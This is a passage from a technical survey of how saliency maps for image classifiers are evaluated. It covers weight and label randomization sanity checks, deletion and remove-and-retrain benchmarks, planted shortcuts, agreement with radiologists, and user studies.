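However it is defined, a saliency map should change when someone replaces the model with a very different one. This requirement is much weaker than the axioms, and experimenters can check it without knowing which pixels the network used. Adebayo and colleagues tested it in two ways: they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and they trained a network on shuffled labels. If an image's map looks the same for the original network and the altered one, it cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

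The logic of these tests comes from statistics, where researchers compare a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of two networks trained on the same CT scans, one with the real diagnoses and the other with diagnoses assigned at random. If both networks produce the same saliency map for a scan, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

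### Scrambling weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they randomized one more layer at each stage, from the final layer, which computes the logits, down to the first, and recomputed the map each time. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest of the network trained, to see which layers a map depended on. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

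The label test compared the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, one that had learned the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Training on the shuffled labels continued until the network gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images it did no better than guessing.

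The tests on photographs used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomized in 17 stages. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The label test used only these small networks. Another network, Inception v4, estimated children's ages from bone X-rays.

To compare two maps of the same image, they used four measures:

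- Spearman rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs of the scores.
- SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows.
- The correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each block of pixels.

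They used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs. As a check, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which maps changed

Gradient maps passed both tests, changing when the model's weights were randomized and when the network was trained on shuffled labels. SmoothGrad maps also changed with shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed both tests too, and its highlighted regions became more disconnected for the network trained on shuffled labels. Its pass on the weight test is less clear-cut than the summary suggests, because its maps from the randomized Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the methods that failed.

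The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed at any stage of the cascade, on any network, or when only one layer was random. For the bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps from the trained network and one with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels visibly changed the guided backpropagation map, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

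Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were in between. After several stages of randomization, their heatmaps still showed the bird in the photograph, and the rank correlation ignoring signs stayed high. But the signs were scrambled, and with signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This change is not visible in a heatmap that shows only the size of each score.

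### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it would fail both tests. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Edges often lie on the object, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the object will find the edge picture convincing.

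They also showed how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. Their example is a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A version with a single row of pixels is enough to see the effect. Let the brightness be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the filter weights −1, 3, −1. The filter's response is positive everywhere away from the ends of the row except at the last dark pixel, where it is −0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.6, and the ReLU blocks it. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to the unblocked positions:

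- away from the edge: −1 + 3 − 1 = 1
- at the last dark pixel: −1 − 1 = −2
- at its two neighbours: 3 − 1 = 2

The gradient map is twice as bright at the edge as elsewhere, even though the filter is untrained. This example explains where edges in a map can come from, but it doesn't prove that every map with edges is uninformative, because the gradient map of a deep network does change with the weights.

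### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks give maps that look similar and have high rank correlation. In reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced the high correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

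One was the black pixels, which get a score of 0 from any network when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation even if the rest is noise. If half the pixels are zero in both, the correlation is above 0.8, and at 80% it is about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

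The other was dropping the signs. A random network's map is roughly the image multiplied by random numbers, so brighter pixels tend to get larger scores, whether positive or negative. Without their signs, two such products have a correlation of 0.42, which accounts for the remaining 0.4. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps fell to 0.

Adebayo and colleagues addressed this in their full paper by reporting the correlation both ways, and the two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the picture rather than the numbers, so a display that discards the signs can mislead even when the scores are correct.

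Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, isolated the effect of the image by computing Integrated Gradients without the factor x − x′. On Inception, the maps without this factor looked random from the third stage of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the ordinary version. Anyone who uses Integrated Gradients can run the same comparison to check whether the outline of a face came from the photograph, in which case it disappears when the factor is removed.

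### Whether the task decides the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit, and a trained network should too. Their saliency maps may therefore look alike even if the method is faithful. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that this confounds the weight test, and that ImageNet may have the same problem because its photographs often show one centred object.

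Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the trained network had to rely on something that a random network would not single out. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect whether a digit was whole. For a whole digit, the guided backpropagation map of this network looked clearly different from that of a random one. In another task, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first and the shape for the second. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random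 network's map covered both.

The plain gradient map also passed these modified tests, so they give no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the whole approach may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They provided example pictures but no similarity measure. The pictures are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned, but they do not show that it reflects finer differences, such as a change from the eyes to the mouth within one face. Face recognition usually works with aligned and cropped photographs of a single face, which are more like the original MNIST task than the espresso and the baboon.

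### What random upper layers leave in place

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by showing that the weight test ranked several saliency methods in nearly the reverse order of a test that blurs parts of the image. Using three ImageNet networks, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how fast the prediction fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) were substantially better than the gradient map, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. LRP shares out the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

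Part of the reason is that the similarity measure rewards noise. For two windows A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a map consists of random noise, the covariance is about zero and little remains of the second factor. With C₂ = 0.0009, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1, and variances of 0.04, the SSIM is at most about 0.01. Pure noise would therefore look like the most model-dependent map of all. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which lowers their similarity scores for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

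The direction of the cascade also matters, because the lower layers keep their trained filters while only the upper layers are random. If those filters do not respond to a lake's surface, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that if the strong group raises the neuron's input, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of raising it more. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing one layer may have even less effect. In ResNet-34, many logits stayed close to their original values after one layer was randomized, so a map that changed completely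 would exaggerate the change in the model.

Binder and colleagues accept that maps should depend on the weights, but they advise using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods that pass it. That seems right, but I don't think their results vindicate guided backpropagation. Its maps still looked the same at the end of the cascade, when no trained filters were left, as the proof by Nie and colleagues would predict. The blurring test also has a weakness. Blurring an object's outlines would lower the score of almost any competent classifier, so a map that traced outlines without regard to the model could do rather well.

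### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revised versions of the test. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a noisy method gains less from its noise. As expected, the gradient map and SmoothGrad scored worse than before, and the score for guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Judging by these figures, the noise that averaging removes explains a small part of the difference between methods.

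The efficient version does without a similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network and calculates how much more disorderly the map has become:

relative rise = (entropy of the new map − entropy of the old map) / entropy of the old map

The entropy is calculated from a histogram of the scores, and is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. The result is the relative rise in entropy, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, contrary to the original verdict. However, the histogram doesn't record which pixels have which scores, so the result would be zero if the randomized network's map had the same scores as the old one on entirely different pixels.

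Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 over 16 combinations of network, data and methods. One of the new versions scored higher in every combination, often by a few hundredths, and none scored above 0.74. In some settings the efficient version ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad below a map of random numbers. The maps from all the real methods changed to some degree, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, passed by the yes-or-no standard. Adebayo and colleagues had failed guided backpropagation because its maps changed so little, and nobody has established how much change is enough.

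### Other maps and vision transformers

Methods other than guided backpropagation also resist random weights. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that a common form of LRP, which keeps only positive contributions, multiplies a chain of matrices whose product approaches rank 1. In a deep enough network, the signal that enters at the top therefore changes only the map's overall brightness. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the proof by Nie and colleagues to this form of LRP and two related methods, all of which remove negative terms during the backward pass. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from SplitLRP, a newer relative of LRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomized. The convolutional layers kept their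 trained weights, so the objection of Binder and colleagues applies fully to this result.

The result of the weight test can depend more on the network's design than on the saliency method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the changes by eye on 15 detections, and all four methods they tried did best on EfficientDet-D0. That network has no ReLUs, so the extra rule in guided backpropagation never applies and the method returns the ordinary gradient. The same is true of most vision transformers, so passing the test on one of them would not be evidence for guided backpropagation as its inventors defined it.

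Researchers now routinely run the weight test on transformers when they propose a new map. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps broke down as the attention layers of DeiT-small became random, though it shows this only in pictures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation to compare existing methods on the transformer ViT-B/16, and omits SSIM because of the work by Binder and colleagues. After full randomization, the methods with correlations closest to zero included the gradient map, SmoothGrad, and GAE, which combines attention with gradients.

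The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the test result. The transformer in *qZACH-ViT* (2026) produces a map as part of its own computation. Its maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure by that measure. But the rank correlation between the two maps' patch scores was negative, and the brightest 10% of each map overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, two patches with scores of 1 and 0.8 in one map and 0.8 and 1 in the other have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their order is reversed. Overlap is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which part of a face scored highest.

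### What a pass proves

A map that passes one of these tests depends on the model's weights or on the labels the model learned. A faithful map must do this, because a map that doesn't depend on the weights cannot show what they do. But a map can depend on the weights and still contain no information about which pixels mattered. For example, software could use the weights to seed a random number generator and give each pixel the next number. Its maps would pass both tests because they would change completely with every new set of weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

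A faithful map may also fail the test, changing little because the random and trained networks respond to the same pixels. A failure is the strongest evidence against a map when the two networks should respond to different parts of the image.

Neither test covers the use of saliency maps to detect attacks, where the model stays fixed and the image changes, whereas the weight test changes the model and keeps the image. For an audit of face recognition, a pass rules out the worst case, in which the map is merely a drawing of the face and would be the same for a fair system and a biased one. A pass does not show that the map would point to the feature that causes the errors. To test that, researchers need models for which they already know what drives the predictions, such as the networks with planted shortcuts that Adebayo studied in later work.

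## Tests with a known right answer, and experiments with people

Testing whether a saliency map is faithful to the model requires a right answer to compare it with. Because that answer is missing, researchers use three substitutes. The first is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how much worse the model's answers get. The second is to delete those pixels and train a new model on the altered images. The third is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that researchers know beforehand what the model relies on. All three methods give definite numbers but can mislead. A faithful map may also be useless to the person looking at it, so other researchers have measured whether people who see maps predict a model's answers better or catch more of its mistakes.

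### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In a deletion test, researchers rank the pixels of an image by their scores in the map, replace the top 10% with black or grey, then the top 20%, and so on, and record the classifier's probability for the class after each step. The faster this probability falls, the better the map scores. The blurring test by Binder and colleagues was a deletion test.

As with perturbation maps, the altered images in deletion tests are unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.5%. So only about 13 of the 76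 points lost reflect missing information, and the other 63 are due to the images being unlike the training data. A map could therefore do well in a deletion test merely because removing the pixels it highlights produces images that confuse the network. Wang and colleagues' 2024 review still describes separating the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar images as challenging.

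Hooker and colleagues also built a small example in which an upside-down ranking looks good. Each data point has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label "yes" if z > 0

Here z, η and ε are random numbers, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z, and the worst possible ranking puts the other twelve first. Yet when the researchers deleted features in that order without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. When they retrained the model, its accuracy did not fall until all twelve were gone.

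The formula shows that the twelve features contain no information about z but do measure the noise η. The fitted model uses them to subtract that noise from the other four features, so blanking them spoils the subtraction. A faithful map of this model should therefore give the twelve some credit. The deletion test is not simply wrong, because it measures how much the fitted model depends on the features, whereas retraining measures what information the data contain.

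Deletion without retraining remains a usual test in 2026. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, use it to compare ten methods on four network designs and three datasets. They black out pixels in steps of 10% and report the same trends with blur or noise in place of black. Their complaint is that existing scores follow the probability of one class only. That suits the question "Why a husky?", but a user may want to know why the model chose a husky and not a shih-tzu, and fur that both dogs have is no answer to that. One of the four scores they propose takes a map made for the comparison, deletes its top pixels and records

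P(shih-tzu) − P(husky)

averaged over all the steps. If the deletion lowers both probabilities by the same amount, the difference stays where it was and the map gets no credit.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset. If a map finds the informative pixels, the retrained networks should do badly. As controls, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. In total, they made 540 altered datasets from ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes).

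The table gives the retrained networks' percentage accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
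| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The three simple maps did worse than both random removal and an edge filter, except that guided backpropagation slightly beat the random ranking at 10% removal, though not at higher levels. Plain SmoothGrad was no improvement. On Birdsnap, the networks still reached 65.0% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, almost as much as with intact pictures.

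Much of this is due to the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives came last and were kept. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the top pixels and removing the rest. On Birdsnap, networks that saw only the 10% of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad scores reached 64.6% accuracy, and those that saw only the lowest 10% reached 65.0%, so both ends of the ranking seem to be informative. Squaring the scores of the three simple maps before ranking, which has the same effect as dropping the signs, made all three slightly better than random. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues has no signs, so this result describes it more closely than the headline result does.

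Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than that. Like SmoothGrad, both start from the derivatives for noisy copies of the image, but Squared SmoothGrad squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives. If a pixel's derivative is 1 for half the copies and −1 for the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 1. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helps so much, but they noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels all over the picture.

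Retraining has its own weaknesses. The map describes the original network, but the test measures a new one. Suppose a face classifier uses only the left eye and a map correctly highlights it. With the left eye removed, the new network can learn to use the right eye, so accuracy hardly changes and a faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone, which is why they tested several levels of removal. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the removed pixels cover exactly the bird, they leave a bird-shaped gap, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR, is designed to reduce this effect.

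### Why blurred maps score better

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) did, using CIFAR-10 because training so many networks on ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar results. When pixels were removed in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smoother, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

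Song, Cha and Seo followed up this suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; latest version for a 2026 workshop). They compared removing random single pixels with removing a random rectangle of the same total area, both chosen without regard to the model. On a collection of bird photographs, the retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when half the pixels were removed individually and 28.2% when they were removed as a rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it can't do the same for a large missing area.

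A map that deletes compact blocks therefore has a great advantage over one that deletes specks, even if it is less faithful. To test this on real maps, Song and colleagues either blurred each map or applied a filter that gives every pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither filter can add information about the model, because each uses only the map. In 81 comparisons for each filter, blurring improved the ROAR score 76 times and the other filter improved it 74 times. With ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Before filtering, a measure of how patchy the maps were accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. Filtering did not have the same effect on Grad-CAM, probably because its maps are already so coarse.

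They also prove that a map's ROAR score can improve even as the map loses all connection with the model. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. The map highlights one of the two pixels, depending on the model. Half the time, deletion removes the second pixel and the label can still be read from the first. If every map is changed to rank the first pixel highest, deletion always removes the label information, so the ROAR score improves, although the map is now the same for every model.

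This casts doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. Accuracy after retraining does not show whether these methods found the pixels that matter or benefited from removing connected regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the patchiness of the maps alongside the ROAR score, rather than giving up ROAR.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can build training data that forces a network to learn a shortcut, then check whether a saliency map highlights it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests without animals. It classified 97% of these images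 as the animal paired with that background in training.

A faithful map of this network should highlight the background. The researchers took 190 images and compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen of the methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the mask of between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise would score almost zero. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

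The ranking changed when the researchers used a second mask, which weighted the background by the map that the same method gives for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad first. This comparison is too lenient to support much, because an edge detector would draw the same bamboo with or without a dog in front of it and would probably pass too. Still, the results with the first mask are some evidence that most of the maps gave weight to the planted background. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a shortcut in a similar way, and a squared and smoothed version of Integrated Gradients outperformed the ordinary one in its tests of faithfulness.

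Whether people draw the right conclusion from such maps is another matter. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and the maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

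| Map shown | Normal model | Model with the background shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

The gradient map and SmoothGrad moved participants' opinions in the right direction. Most participants who saw the shortcut model noted that the map did not highlight what they had expected, but the ratings were widely spread and some people still recommended the model. Participants were firmer about a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they based those ratings mainly on its predictions. The maps would not have helped them much, because the map for a training image with a wrong label was similar to the map from a model that had learned the right label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

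Planted shortcuts are also cruder than natural ones. If every bird in the training images has sky behind it, a network can recognize birds from the sky alone, while a real model may combine a shortcut with legitimate features. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that a method that works on data with a known answer may not work on the data a user cares about.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

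The researchers in the background experiment knew what to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore compared known with unknown shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. With the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the patient's stage of growth, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty.

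They checked each network by adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every class and each of the three signals.

When the shortcut was known, they measured how similar the maps for images with the tag were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They did this for both kinds of network, because a map that highlights the tag even when the network doesn't use it would be a false alarm.

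| Map | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, clean network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A conspicuous object with sharp edges tends to light up whether or not the network relies on it, so an auditor who sees it highlighted learns little without a clean network for comparison. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. All four maps look useful, and guided backpropagation looks best, if one considers only the networks that rely on the tag. To classify the networks, the researchers added the tag and watched the prediction, which is a more direct test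 and needs no map.

For an unknown shortcut, they assumed that the user looks only at ordinary images, without the tag. A map can only highlight what is in the picture, so the user could detect the shortcut only if the maps looked odd in some other way. Maps of ordinary images from a network with the shortcut and from a clean one had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and of 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The maps from the first three methods did change noticeably, but a user normally has only one of the two networks, and a difference on pictures without a tag gives no reason to look for tags. Noisy gradient maps from two clean networks might well differ just as much.

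No method revealed that the network was reacting to the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. Blur is a property of a region, not an object in it, so a heatmap can't show that the network reacted to an area's sharpness rather than its content.

In the accompanying experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided 200 participants into two groups and told one of them about possible shortcuts. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5, using SmoothGrad, one of two other kinds of explanation, or the predictions alone. The median rating of the shortcut model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, whether or not participants had been warned. SmoothGrad therefore made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Only the participants who had been warned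 and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV is a method in which the user names a concept, such as stripes, and measures how strongly a class depends on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches the more positive conclusion that some explanations may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues advise that a saliency map can help confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, provided that the user picks images containing the shortcut and computes the map for the associated class. For example, someone who suspects that a face classifier relies on make-up would need photographs of people wearing make-up.

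### Agreement with radiologists

In medicine, an expert's opinion is the obvious reference for judging a saliency map. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study in which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the regions that showed each of ten conditions in a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays to provide a human score for comparison with the maps.

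Saporta's team used two scores. Overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of 100 pixels each with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Hit rate is the share of X-rays on which the highest-scoring point lies inside the outlined region. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap was 24% below that of the three radiologists and its hit rate 29% below. For lung lesions, which are often small, its overlap was 76% lower. It did worst on small regions and complicated shapes, perhaps because software has to stretch a 14-by-14 grid over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. For two of the ten conditions, however, Grad-CAM had a significantly higher overlap than the radiologists.

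These figures measure plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. They would measure faithfulness only if the network relied on the same regions as radiologists, and the map is meant to show whether it does. If a network relies on the hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and gets an overlap of zero. A map that outlines the lungs whatever the network does may still get a good score. When the overlap is low, the network may be relying on the wrong region, the map may misrepresent what the network uses, or both.

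For example, the network detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 and a hit rate of 36%. These results don't establish whether the network recognised the devices by something else in the picture or whether the map failed to show that it was looking at them. Saporta's team make the same argument and conclude that people should not use saliency maps to judge where a model looks.

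Plausibility scores are still common in medical imaging. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review does not cover its errors, where a map would be most useful. *MedicalPatchNet* compares its network, which classifies X-rays patch by patch and so needs no separate map, with Grad-CAM on the regions that Saporta's radiologists outlined. A high score on this comparison is encouraging for someone who wants a network to locate disease, but it is not evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

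### Predicting a model's answers

People who understand a model should be able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this ability in 64 participants with a technical background. The model was a VGG-16 network that recognises 20 kinds of object in photographs, and the researchers deliberately kept its accuracy below the best possible. For each of 14 new photographs, participants had to say whether the model would recognise the cat or horse in it. They first saw 12 similar photographs with the model's results, six correct and six wrong. Half the participants also saw LRP saliency maps for these 12, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph. Participants earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct answer.

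Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct prediction in 14 photographs. They were no more confident. The maps had a much larger effect on what people talked about. When asked what the model responds to, participants with maps named parts or features of the animal, such as legs or outline, in 84% of their answers, compared with 55% for those without. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background, colour or picture quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that these general properties may also matter to the model, and that a map may draw attention away from them because it cannot show them.

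Participants found the model's errors harder to predict than its correct answers. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79% of the cases in which the model recognised the animal, but only 37% of those in which it missed one and 47% of those in which it reported an animal that was not there. They expected the model to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. When the model misses an animal, the map is nearly blank because it shows evidence for the class, and there is little of it. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare types of error, so the percentages for the three outcomes are rough.

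Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Ribeiro and others, in which maps worked as hoped. The researchers had deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted it less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The conditions were favourable, with two classes and one shortcut that was obvious in the pictures. In another study they describe, participants tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Highlighted words made them trust the model's predictions more, even when the words were chosen at random.

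In many applications, a person and a model make decisions together. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether maps improve their joint performance on ImageNet photographs and on the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, with both ordinary and adversarial images. Overall, maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images from the training set. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the model alone. These results also correlated poorly with the automatic scores that researchers use to rank saliency methods, so a developer who chooses the map with the best score has little reason to expect it to help users the most.

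## How much maps change when the image barely changes

Two photographs that look identical to a person can have very different saliency maps, even when the model classifies them the same way. Since 2017, researchers have tested this by making changes too small to see and comparing the maps before and after. Their results matter for detecting attacks because an adversarial example is also a slightly changed image.

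### The same prediction with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. For each photograph they computed a gradient map, an Integrated Gradients map and a DeepLIFT map. They compared each map before and after a small change to the photograph, using rank correlation and counting how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

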